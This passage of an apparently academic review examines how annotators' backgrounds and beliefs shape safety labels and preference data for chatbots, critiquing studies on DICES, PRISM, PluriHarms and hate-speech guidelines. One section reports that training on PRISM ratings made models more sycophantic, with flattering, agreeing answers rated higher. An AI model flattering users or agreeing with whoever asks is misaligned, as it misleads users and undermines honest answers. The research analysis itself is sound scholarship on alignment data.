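Developers also need labels for their chatbots' replies. A reply can be harmless by itself and still be a bad answer to the message before it, so annotators have to judge the two together. DICES, a public dataset from Google, contains such labels from an unusually large number of people. Its two sets of conversations are the ones Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos tested for polarisation.

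### The conversations and the annotators

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) draws its conversations from a collection of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each conversation has at most five turns, and annotators rate only the chatbot's last reply.

| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
| Annotators | 123, all in the United States | 173, in the United States and India |
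| Ratings per conversation | 123 | 60 to 70 |
| Safety questions | 16 | 24 |
| Annotators later excluded for poor work | 19 | 13 |

The safety questions cover harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. Annotators answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to each, and a single "yes" makes their overall rating "unsafe". Someone who thinks a reply is racist and someone who thinks it advertises a product therefore give the same overall rating. The rule also means that occasional mistakes can make many overall ratings wrong. An annotator who wrongly answers "yes" to 2% of questions would rate 28% of harmless replies unsafe if there were 16 questions per reply, and 38% if there were 24.

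After the exclusions, DICES-350 had 104 annotators: 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. They rated about 60% of replies safe and 33% unsafe, and were unsure about the rest.

The annotator survey covered gender, sexual orientation, race, age, education, native language and disability. It did not cover politics, religion, or attitudes to race or free speech, so researchers cannot use DICES to test the prediction about beliefs. Aroyo and colleagues treat demographic categories as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure.

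To find poor work, the researchers looked for annotators who answered unusually fast, gave every conversation the same rating, or disagreed with others unusually often, then checked those annotators by hand. Treating disagreement as a possible sign of poor work brings back part of the neutral-annotator assumption.

Google's safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their labels differed from the annotators' majority on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. The experts were stricter even though an annotator needed to answer "yes" to just one of 16 questions to rate a reply unsafe. The experts belonged to the team that writes Google's rating guidelines, so their labels show how the company applies its own rules.

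### Which annotators flagged more

In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report that 70% of Black annotators rated the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of white annotators. They suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans more sensitive to the subject.

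But their figures also imply that 64% of the remaining annotators, who were Asian, Latino or multiracial, rated the reply unsafe. White annotators were the exception, so a family history of lynching is probably not the whole explanation. Another possible explanation, based on CDA, is that the reply contains no harmful word, so readers have to supply what a lynching tree was and what it means to send someone off to find one. White annotators may have been less likely to do so. Still, a gap this large between groups of 23 and 25 people would arise by chance about 2% of the time, and the researchers had 350 conversations to choose from.

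To look for patterns across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues combined the two sets, which gave them about 101,000 ratings from 252 annotators. In simplified form, they modelled each rating as a position on a hidden scale:

y_ij = p_j + β·x_i + u_i + e_ij

Here p_j is how unsafe conversation j seems to annotators in general, x_i records annotator i's race, gender, age and education, u_i is the personal strictness that these traits don't explain, and e_ij is error. A low y_ij produces the rating "safe", a high one "unsafe", and one in a narrow band between them "unsure". Unlike the earlier test model, this one divides strictness into demographic and personal parts, but it has no measure of ideology. Further versions add interactions, such as those between race and gender and between race and the severity of the conversation.

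The model is a probit, so each effect is a shift along a normal curve, not an odds ratio as the paper presents it. The table converts the published estimates into percentages, starting from an assumed 20% in each column. The same conversion reproduces, to within one percentage point, the paper's estimate that Indigenous annotators flagged 20% of benign conversations and 53% of extreme ones.

| Annotators | Number | Flagged, if white annotators flag 20% | Flagged by women, if men in the same group flag 20% | Extreme conversations flagged, if the group flags 20% of benign ones |
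|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 48 | 20% | 27% | 39% |
| East Asian | 24 | 7% | 9% | 42% |
| Black | 30 | 24% | 19% | 40% |
| Latino | 36 | 28% | 26% | 45% |
| Indigenous | 10 | 49% | 32% | 52% |
| South Asian | 46 | 61% | 44% | 45% |

In Homan and colleagues' simpler model, which leaves out combinations of characteristics and supplies the table's first column of percentages, South Asian and Indigenous annotators clearly flagged more than white annotators, and East Asian annotators clearly flagged less. This contradicts their conclusion that race matters only in combination with other characteristics. The mistake probably comes from their more complex model, where the figure for race alone describes only men with a college degree in the first phase of data collection.

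The gender gap in flagging varied by race. White and South Asian women flagged more often than men of the same group, while East Asian women flagged less often than East Asian men. Only the East Asian gap differs from the white one by more than the model's uncertainty. CDA does not predict this difference, and a critical discourse analyst would want to know what the East Asian women believed about the replies or the task.

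Age had a clearer effect. If members of Generation Z flagged 40% of conversations, people from Generation X and older would flag about 20%. One passage in the paper reverses this, but the estimates and the discussion both indicate that younger people flagged more. The order changed for the lynching conversation, where 67% of the oldest group and 55% of Generation Z rated the reply unsafe. This could reflect an interaction between annotator and content, but with 27 people in the oldest group and 49 in Generation Z, the gap could easily be chance.

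Raters of the same race, gender, age and education varied widely. In a group that flags 20% of conversations on average, a rater one standard deviation stricter than average would flag about 49% by the model's estimate, and a rater one standard deviation more lenient would flag about 5%.

### Severity, type of harm and country

Members of the research team had sorted about half of the conversations by severity, from "benign" to "extreme". All groups flagged extreme conversations more often than benign ones, but Homan and colleagues report that the increase was 33 percentage points for Indigenous annotators and 11 for white annotators. Much of that difference arises because white annotators started from a lower rate. They flagged only about 7% of benign conversations, and near zero the same shift along the normal curve produces fewer percentage points. If both groups started from 20%, the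 increases would be 32 points for Indigenous annotators and 19 for white annotators, as the table's last column shows. The remaining difference is based on the ratings of only ten Indigenous annotators.

Testing the direction and implicitness predictions requires a record of whom a reply disparages and whether it does so openly, and severity is also a poor substitute for that record. About 22% of the conversations in DICES-350 concern race, 14% politics and 10% gender, so researchers could test whether the gaps between groups depend on the topic, but Homan and colleagues did not. They also merged all the safety questions into one rating, so their results cannot show whether groups differed over bias, misinformation or something else.

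In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) developed a way to compare groups of raters by type of violation. They check whether a group gives higher scores to replies that are more likely to be violations, and whether its scores separate violations from other replies. This helps distinguish people who see severity differently from people who merely use the scale differently. But they designed the method for ratings with several steps, and the DICES questions offer only "yes", "no" and "unsure".

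The large effect for South Asian annotators may be partly due to country, which the model does not include. Many of the DICES-990 annotators lived in India. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reanalysed that set with a similar model in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. Adding age, gender and ethnicity to the model reduced the unexplained variance between annotators by 7.4%, and then adding the "cultural zone" of each annotator's country reduced the remaining variance by 6.5%.

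These zones group countries by their populations' average answers to the World Values Survey. The DICES-990 annotators lived in only two countries, so the result shows only that people in India and the United States rated differently. Possible reasons include differences in values, in English, or in how people understood the job. Saakyan and colleagues did not measure any annotator's values.

Saakyan and colleagues also estimated that 130 conversations, or 13.1% of the set, would probably be called unsafe by a majority in one country but not in the other. In 107 of these, only the Indian majority would call the conversation unsafe, and in 23 only the American majority would. General strictness could explain most of the 107, because a stricter group will reach a majority on many borderline conversations that a more lenient group lets through. It cannot explain the 23, although some of those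 will be chance. The estimate counts any conversation for which such a split is more likely than not. Across the datasets they examined, a stricter cut-off reduced the share from about 10% to about 3%.

### Fitting a rule to each annotator

The model used by Homan and colleagues can show that younger people flag more, but not which replies they object to. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, start from the content of the conversations. Their Annotator Policy Models summarise each annotator's labels as a short rule, in four steps:

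1. Draw up a list of concepts. The list for DICES has 54, including "threats of violence", "target: a child" and "model: changing the subject".
2. Have a language model mark which concepts are present in each conversation. For DICES this was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model.
3. Fit a simple rule that predicts one annotator's labels from those marks.
4. Compare the rules of different annotators, and list what appears in one but not in the other.

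The rule can take two forms. One is a set of alternatives, such as "unsafe if the conversation contains a threat, or if it contains a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject". The other adds up weights:

log-odds of "unsafe" = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₅₄c₅₄

Each c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and no weight w may be negative. In both forms, a conversation counts as safe unless some concept makes it unsafe, and no concept can make it safer. Oesterling and colleagues chose this constraint to avoid silly rules such as "safe if it mentions food".

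They first tested the method on language models that had labelled two other safety datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix. They report accuracy above 80% in the abstract, but only five of the 20 accuracy figures for language models are that high. The 20 figures range from 71% to 83% and average about 78%. On WildGuardMix, rules of the first form missed between 38% and 52% of the texts that the language models had labelled unsafe.

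A more convincing test instructed GPT-4o to label text as two invented annotators, "Alice", who would treat weapons as safe, and "Bob", who would treat drugs as safe. The fitted rules recovered this difference, with Alice's relying on concepts related to drugs and Bob's on concepts related to weapons. But the difference was large and concerned the topic of the text, which is easy to mark as present or absent.

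On human labels, the rules were about 90% accurate for BeaverTails and 76% for WildGuardMix. Both datasets have one official label per text, so these figures do not measure how well a rule describes an individual. Oesterling and colleagues report no accuracy for the DICES annotators, the only individuals they study. This is a serious gap because 54 concepts form 24,804 combinations of three, and with only 350 conversations, some combinations will match a person's labels by luck. The researchers also fitted rules to all 123 annotators, including the 19 excluded for poor work, so some rules may describe careless labeling.

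### Misread instructions, unclear policy or different values

Oesterling and colleagues want to separate three sources of disagreement because each needs a different remedy. If annotators misread the task, the developer should train them better. An ambiguous policy needs rewriting, and a difference in values needs discussion about whose view should count.

To find the first two, the researchers compared each annotator's rule with a rule fitted to the experts' labels. Some annotators' rules flagged conversations in which the user was offensive but the chatbot's reply was acceptable. The researchers conclude that these annotators had rated the whole conversation by mistake. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and others objected when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers attribute both objections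 to the policy, which does not say whether such replies are safe.

The rules alone do not support these distinctions. Suppose an annotator flags the reply about the lynching tree. They may have misread the task and rated the user's message, or they may have understood the task and judged a friendly reply to such a message harmful. Both would produce a rule that combines an offensive user with a friendly chatbot. Reminding annotators to rate only the last reply would help distinguish the two explanations, because people who had misread the task should then change their labels and the others should not. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the method shows what annotators disagree about but not why.

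The comparison also leaves out most of the disagreement with the experts. It identifies rules that an annotator has and the experts lack, which can only explain why an annotator calls a reply unsafe when the experts call it safe. The majority of annotators disagreed with the experts in this direction on 4% of conversations and in the opposite direction on 30%. A list of what the experts objected to and annotators accepted might have been more informative.

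For differences of values, the researchers compared demographic groups. They took the majority label within each group, fitted a rule to it and compared the rules. One contrast is between Millennials and people from Generation X or older. The Millennials' rule contained a combination that the older group's lacked:

- the conversation presents a false claim as true
- the chatbot is kind and empathetic
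- the chatbot changes the subject

In one conversation that contained all three concepts, the user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot responded warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, while the older group was more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues take such contrasts to show that groups disagree about how a chatbot should respond to misinformation.

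The contrast could arise from a much smaller difference. If 19 of the 36 Millennials (53%) and 15 of the 31 older annotators (48%) had called the reply unsafe, the two groups would still have opposite majority labels. Homan and colleagues also found that younger people flag more in general. Because the rules can only add reasons to call something unsafe, a group that is slightly stricter about everything will tend to acquire extra rules, which will look like special concerns about particular topics.

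As a check, the researchers calculated how many of the conversations that only one group called unsafe matched that group's unique rules but not the shared ones. They report that this happened often. But they apparently used the same conversations to fit the rules, so rules that captured chance patterns would also do well. Repeating the calculation with randomly formed groups, a comparison Orlikowski and colleagues made for their group layers, would show how much of the result to expect from chance.

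The causes of disagreement that the researchers looked for also depended partly on whom they compared. They looked for misreadings and unclear policy when individuals differed from the experts, and for differences in values when demographic groups differed from one another. But an individual can also differ from the experts because of unusual values, and a group can differ from others because its members misread the instructions, for example if many of them speak English as a second language.

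Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the unique rules of under-represented groups to the majority's rule, so that a classifier would catch what any group considers harmful. This would protect groups that want more replies flagged, but it wouldn't help people who think a classifier flags too much, such as community members who regard a reclaimed slur as harmless. No rule in this system can make a text count as safer.

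### The language model as a reader

The comparison depends on the second step, in which a language model labels the concepts. Oesterling and colleagues describe these labels as factual and free of interpretation. They reason that if everyone's rule uses the same facts, differences between the rules must come from how people weigh those facts.

This is plausible for a concept like "use or acquisition of weapons", but much less so for others on the DICES list. To mark "model: feigning ignorance", a reader has to decide that the chatbot is pretending, and to mark "manipulative or coordinated misinformation", they have to judge motive. The list also includes "hate speech or slurs" and "non-violent unethical behavior", which are close to the harm labels that the concepts are supposed to explain.

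CDA implies that annotators can differ before they weigh anything, because they do not all find the same things in a text. In the notation of the method, if g turns a text x into concepts and f turns concepts into a label, annotator k's label is

f_k(g(x))

with one g for everybody. On Fairclough's account it should be

f_k(g_k(x))

because each reader brings different members' resources. When g is fixed, any difference between the annotators' readings has to appear as a difference between their rules.

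Suppose Ruth and Daniel have the same rule, to flag contempt for immigrants. Ruth sees contempt only in comments with slurs, while Daniel also sees it in the comment about learning the language. If the language model detects contempt where Daniel does, his fitted rule will be "unsafe if there is contempt" and hers "unsafe if there is contempt and a slur". Ruth would then appear to tolerate polite contempt, although she saw none in that comment. If the model detects contempt only where Ruth does, her rule will look simple and Daniel's labels will look erratic. Either way, the researcher would not discover that they have the same rule.

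Another language model might also mark the concepts differently. Oesterling and colleagues used five models as annotators, and the models' safety labels differed on 10% to 20% of the BeaverTails texts. Their labels could well differ on whether a chatbot is feigning ignorance, too. The researchers acknowledge that their results depend on how they chose and marked the concepts, and they recommend concepts that nobody would dispute.

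Restricting the list to such concepts would make the marks more reliable, but it would remove much of what is important in CDA. The DICES list already has no concept for irony, insinuation or assumptions that a writer takes for granted. An annotator who consistently objects to those would look inconsistent, because the rule cannot represent them. It would be better to keep the disputed concepts and have them marked by people with different politics and by several language models. If Ruth's and Daniel's fitted rules changed depending on who had marked the concepts, the researcher would know that Ruth and Daniel disagreed about what the text meant.

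## Preference data from people of different politics and backgrounds

Developers also train chatbots on preferences between answers, which come from people or from a model applying written principles. If liberals and conservatives prefer different answers, a chatbot trained on liberals' preferences should behave differently from one trained on conservatives'. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained such pairs of models in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* and found small differences between them.

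### What a preference records

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers choose the more helpful and honest of two answers, or the more harmful one if they were trying to provoke the model. Anthropic evaluated workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were, guessing that people who write well also judge well. It did not remove anyone for disagreeing with others. Average agreement was only about 63%, or 0.26 after correcting for the 50% agreement expected by chance.

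OpenAI's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, or 0.45 after the same correction, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI had first screened about 40 people for their ability to spot harmful answers and their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. The screening may explain some of the higher agreement, since people who pass a test tend to share the standards of whoever wrote it.

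Asking which of two answers is more harmful has an advantage over asking for a rating. In the test model, the difference between one person's ratings of two answers depends only on average harm (p), the product of ideology and content (β·b·c) and error (e):

y_i1 − y_i2 = (p_1 − p_2) + β·b_i·(c_1 − c_2) + (e_i1 − e_i2)

An annotator's overall strictness doesn't affect which of two answers they prefer, because someone who finds everything harmful adds the same amount to both answers' harm ratings. Any remaining link between annotators' politics and their choices must come from the interaction that CDA predicts.

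Most preference data lose this advantage because people choose the answer they like better overall. Suppose a chatbot gives a frank answer and a cautious one when asked whether immigrants should have to learn the language. Ruth and Daniel both rate the frank answer 8 for helpfulness and the cautious one 5. Both rate the cautious answer 0 for harm, but Ruth rates the frank one 2 and Daniel rates it 5. If they subtract harm from helpfulness, Ruth prefers the frank answer (6 to 5) and Daniel prefers the cautious one (5 to 3).

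But Daniel would still choose the cautious answer if he saw only 2 points of harm in the frank one and counted each point double, which would leave the frank answer with 4. If the cautious answer were longer, and both of them valued the extra length at 2 points, Ruth would choose it too (7 to 6) despite seeing little harm in the frank one. CDA is a theory about how much harm Daniel sees, which we can't infer from his choice.

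Asking annotators about helpfulness and safety separately raises agreement somewhat. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 61.7% of choices when giving one overall preference, 69.0% when judging only helpfulness and 66.5% when judging only safety. The safety figure is still only a third of the way from chance (50%) to full agreement.

### Ratings of answers about gender

Ali and colleagues asked participants to rate five qualities separately: toxicity, stereotypical gender bias, helpfulness, sensitivity and openness, and emotional awareness, which means recognising and considering the user's feelings. The 1,095 participants lived in the United States and Germany, and 587 were liberals, 300 centrists and 208 conservatives. Each person read definitions of the qualities and rated five answers on each one, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced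 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, and about three people rated each answer.

All the prompts concerned gender. A small open model without safety filtering generated the answers. The researchers either gave it no instruction or told it to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person or with a focus on equality.

The table gives odds ratios for agreeing that an answer has each quality. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

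| Quality | Men compared with women | Conservatives compared with liberals | Black compared with white participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.82* | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Stereotypical bias | 0.79* | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Emotional awareness | 1.01 | 1.27* | 1.44* |
| Sensitivity | 1.07 | 1.28* | 1.58* |
| Helpfulness | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Ali and colleagues present these ratios as percentages, such as men rating answers "18% less toxic", which makes the differences sound larger than they are. If 30% of women agree that an answer is toxic, an odds ratio of 0.82 implies that 26% of men do. If half of liberals call an answer emotionally aware, 56% of conservatives would.

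In *ModelCitizens*, people who were not women flagged more posts about women than women did, whereas in Ali's study men saw less toxicity than women did. This may be because *ModelCitizens* annotators were asked about harm to the group, while Ali's participants gave their own judgement of an answer.

Politics made no significant difference to ratings of toxicity. The direction prediction could still hold, because conservatives may have been more lenient than liberals towards the answers written for a Republican or a patriarch, and harsher towards those that promoted equality. The two effects would cancel out, as they do in Ruth's and Daniel's averages. The statistical model adjusts for the instruction but does not test whether the effect of politics depends on it. Ali and colleagues have published their dataset, one of the few with texts that lean both ways, so other researchers could run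 this test.

### Models trained on one group's ratings

To see whether these differences reach a model's behaviour, Ali and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same prompt, training reduces

−log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)), with s(y) = log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, π_ref(y) is that probability before training, and σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

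The researchers trained seven open models separately on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 or classified them as emotionally aware or not.

Models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's, about a seventh of the 0.242 reduction from training on everyone's ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness gave emotionally aware answers 4.9 percentage points more often than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on white and Black participants' ratings was 4.6 points. Both gaps are more than half the 8.3-point increase from training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness.

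Conservatives had rated more answers as emotionally aware, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. A lenient standard could have this effect, because if conservatives approved of some answers that GPT-4o-mini would score as unaware, training on their ratings would do less to raise GPT-4o-mini's scores. Conservatives might still consider the model trained on their ratings the more aware of the two, but nobody asked them. Two experts agreed with 85% of GPT-4o-mini's scores in a sample of 50 answers, but they were applying their own standards, which conservatives may not share.

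Each participant rated five answers drawn at random. These would seldom answer the same prompt, so the training pairs probably combine different people's ratings. A rater's strictness therefore does not cancel out the way it does when one person compares two answers. The gaps between models may reflect how readily each group agreed with a statement rather than which answers it thought better.

The p-values of 0.01 or less make these results look more secure than they are. All seven models learned from the same ratings, so a quirk in one group's ratings would appear in all seven. The groups also rated different answers. The 208 conservatives gave about 1,040 ratings of emotional awareness, and if the researchers randomly drew the same number from liberals, those ratings would cover fewer than half of the answers the conservatives rated. Training models on ratings from randomly formed groups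 would show how large a gap to expect by chance.

The effect of raters' politics on a model's harmfulness remains untested. Ali and colleagues did not train models on liberals' and conservatives' toxicity ratings, because those ratings had not differed on average. They did train models on the two groups' ratings of emotional awareness, and those models did not differ significantly in toxicity.

### Ways of combining the ratings

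Ali and colleagues also trained models on everyone's toxicity ratings, combined in five ways. The number of labels in the table is an estimate based on the size of the dataset and the share of answers on which raters agreed.

| Method | Labels available | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | 0.158 |
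| Take one person's rating | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | about 260 | 0.039 |

They conclude that disagreement between raters contains useful information, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. However, keeping every rating also provided about three times as many labels, and they do not mention controlling for this. Using only unanimous answers reduced toxicity the least, but there were very few of them.

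The averaging result is more informative because averaging used the same number of labels as majority voting and did almost as well as keeping every rating. An average loses the disagreement between raters, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 give the same result as three ratings of 3, but it preserves some of the strength of their opinions. Majority voting suits a five-point scale badly because three raters often choose three different points. When that happened, the researchers picked one of the three at random, which would explain why majority voting barely beat using one person's rating. The experiment supports keeping the intensity of ratings, but gives little evidence on whether a model benefits from learning minority opinions.

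A less toxic model may not represent dissenters any better. Someone who thought most of the answers were acceptable might find a much less toxic model overcautious.

### What people ask about in PRISM

Ali's participants all rated answers from one pool. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) instead had participants write their own prompts. It recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from "terrible" to "perfect" before continuing the conversation with their favourite. Each person held about six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. The dataset links its 8,011 conversations to details about each person, including age, gender, ethnicity, religion and country.

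People's backgrounds were related to what they asked about. After adjusting for the type of conversation, 11% of the tested links between identity and topic were significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. But most clusters of similar prompts came from people at least as diverse as random sampling would produce. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. People who asked the same thing still differed over the answers.

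The models people preferred also depended on the topic. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unrestricted ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the reverse. A group that chooses more controversial topics could therefore seem to favour Zephyr even if everyone had the same taste. To reduce this problem, Kirk and colleagues compared groups using only participants with equal numbers of each type of conversation. Google's PaLM 2 still ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among Africans. Some of these shifts are probably due to chance, because rankings from random samples of 100 people varied a lot.

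Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a few people choose one model for everybody. When 100 American men chose, the average American was worse off than when a representative 100 did. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction rose but non-white Americans were less satisfied. Even the most popular model would be the favourite only 45% of the time when shown beside three others, compared with 25% by chance. It can therefore matter whose preferences a developer counts when picking between finished models, although the simulation does not show how much this matters in training.

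PRISM's ratings are a poor guide to harm. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared answers to the same prompt and estimated how much each feature changed the rating, on a scale of 1 to 100. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, although the models had instructions to stay under 50 words. More relevant answers scored 3.7 points higher, and answers with more lists and headings scored 1.9 points higher. Refusals and disclaimers lowered the rating by 2.1 points, while words of caution made practically no difference (0.05).

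Despite that last figure, people said safety mattered to them, rating its importance 80 out of 100 in a survey beforehand. Words of caution were also unrelated to how safe participants thought an answer was, so counting them is a bad way to measure safety. But if one group rates cautious answers higher, a researcher would first have to rule out that those answers were simply longer.

### Learning from everyone or from one person

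Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 of the participants back to try models trained on the PRISM ratings. One model was trained on everyone's ratings together, and another also learned a separate set of numbers for each person. Without knowing which model was which, participants compared these with the original model and with a version that received a written description of the participant.

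After seeing one answer from each model, participants chose the personal model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the version with a description 17.7%. After longer conversations, they rated the personal model only 1.5 points out of 100 above the pooled one. Demographic descriptions did particularly badly, averaging 52 points compared with 65 for the personal model, although the models given descriptions also wrote the shortest answers.

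People's disagreements may still matter despite the small gain from personal training, because people reveal something about their views in what they ask. Ruth might ask why immigrants refuse to learn the language, and Daniel why everyone blames immigrants. If each gives higher ratings to answers that accept the assumption in the question, their preferences conflict, but a single model can satisfy both by agreeing with whoever is asking. Ideological disagreement among raters would then make a model more likely to agree with its users instead of giving it a political lean.

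The follow-up gives this idea some indirect support. A language model graded all the answers for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement, flattery and avoidance of disagreement. Training on PRISM raised the average sycophancy score by half a point on a ten-point scale. Among answers of equal length, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher. However, the grades covered flattery on any subject, and neither PRISM nor the follow-up compared people by their politics.

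Unstable ratings may be another reason for the small gain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 683 cases in PRISM where someone had rated nearly the same exchange twice, and in 20% of them the ratings were at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that the person had no real preference. The person may instead have been reacting reasonably to the other answers on the screen, since a plain greeting looks better beside three bad answers.

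### Measured beliefs

No published preference dataset appears to include both people's choices between answers and their scores on scales of political or racial belief. According to *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), the Community Alignment Dataset records political stance, but a stance is a single label, much like the one Ali and colleagues used. The belief prediction therefore remains untested for preferences.

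PRISM comes closest to measuring ideology, with its survey of what people want from an AI, such as factual answers or answers that reflect their values. Chen and colleagues found that people who gave a quality higher priority tended to favour models that other participants considered strong in it. But the most useful personal information they tried improved predictions of which answer someone would prefer by only 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of what people in general prefer. Wanting factual answers is also very different from having an ideology in van Dijk's sense.

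*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) measured participants' values and moral beliefs, but it collected harm ratings rather than preferences. 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 AI prompts from 0 to 100. They also answered questionnaires on their values, moral views and empathy, and the researchers reduced the answers to three broad factors.

These factors and ten demographic characteristics together explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when interactions among the characteristics were included. The content of the prompts explained 27%. Experience of online abuse and time on social media were the strongest predictors of high ratings, while education, being male and being liberal predicted lower ones. The belief factors were not among the strongest predictors, which counts mildly against the belief prediction. But the researchers call the factors only weakly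 interpretable, and because the factors blend many values, they are a much less precise measure than the questions about racism that Sap and colleagues used.

Chance could also produce a figure like 2.3%. If differences in strictness made up a fifth of the variance, 13 random numbers attached to each of the 100 people would explain about 2.6% of the variance on average. The published significance tests don't rule this out, because the model treats one person's 150 ratings as if they came from different people.

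Beliefs may also matter only for certain prompts. Li and colleagues found that political affiliation slightly changed how much weight people gave to harm to children. Most of their categories, such as crime and self-harm, do not set one social group against another, so they are a weak test of the direction prediction.

Using the same ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how consistent annotators were. Inconsistent ratings are therefore unlikely to produce false political differences. They could still shift the overall result, because the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful than the other half did, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent judgements make harm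 ratings too permissive. But people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to contradict themselves, so a strict annotator can look consistent without having considered the prompts more carefully.

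## Labels made under a written policy, by people and by language models

The people who rated chatbot answers for PRISM gave their own opinions, but a company that moderates posts usually wants annotators to apply its rules. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, argues that a precise codebook minimizes subjectivity, so a team can hire annotators without regard to their background. If so, CDA may describe how people read, but it matters little for classifiers trained on labels made under strict rules.

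NVIDIA used in-house annotators for part of the training data of a recent safety classifier. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* that such labels can reflect annotators' cultural backgrounds and their interpretations of the policy, even with guidelines and quality checks.

### Detailed guidelines and agreement

Röttger and colleagues tested the effect of instructions by having 60 annotators each label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They randomly assigned 20 people to each of three sets of instructions. One group gave their own view. Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. A control group made the same decision with only a short definition.

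| Instructions | Pairs of annotators who agreed | Fleiss' kappa | Share of the rarer label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 | 20% |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 17% |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 20% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The guidelines therefore seem to have had little effect on how much hate speech people found, but they removed about three quarters of the disagreement over which tweets contained it. If all the disagreement had come from tweets that split a group ten to ten, about 99 tweets would have split the people giving their own view and 24 would have split those with guidelines.

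The short definition made little difference. The control group, which was given it, disagreed about much the same tweets as the people giving their own view, which suggests that the control group also relied on personal opinion. The Maltese annotators who had only the Criminal Code's definition may have done the same.

These results support the task prediction. Annotators were assigned to the groups at random, so prior differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a gap this large. However, a stronger test of CDA would be whether the guidelines mainly reduced political disagreement, and the published comparison can't show this because it does not divide annotators by politics.

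Later projects had less success with shared definitions. For *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), three of the researchers relabelled tweets using the United Nations' definition of hate speech and their own standards for telling the labels apart. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.52, compared with 0.71 for sentiment and 0.68 for stance. Carelessness is an unlikely reason, since the same three people agreed more on the other tasks.

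*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on German-language TikTok, split the judgement into two questions, as the Maltese team had done. Annotators agreed more on what a text referred to (alpha 0.57 to 0.59) than on the attitude it expressed (0.43 to 0.49). Pairs of annotators agreed on more than 90% of texts on clear-cut topics but only 56% to 69% on contested ones. CDA would predict this gap between topics, although texts on contested topics may also be harder to understand.

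Neither project compared two sets of instructions, so we can't tell how much each project's definitions helped. The higher figure in the 2021 experiment could be due to longer guidelines or easier tweets. Röttger and colleagues do not expect guidelines to eliminate subjectivity, because no guidelines cover every case. Facebook's guidelines were 300 pages long when a whistleblower shared them in 2021.

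### Consistency and neutrality

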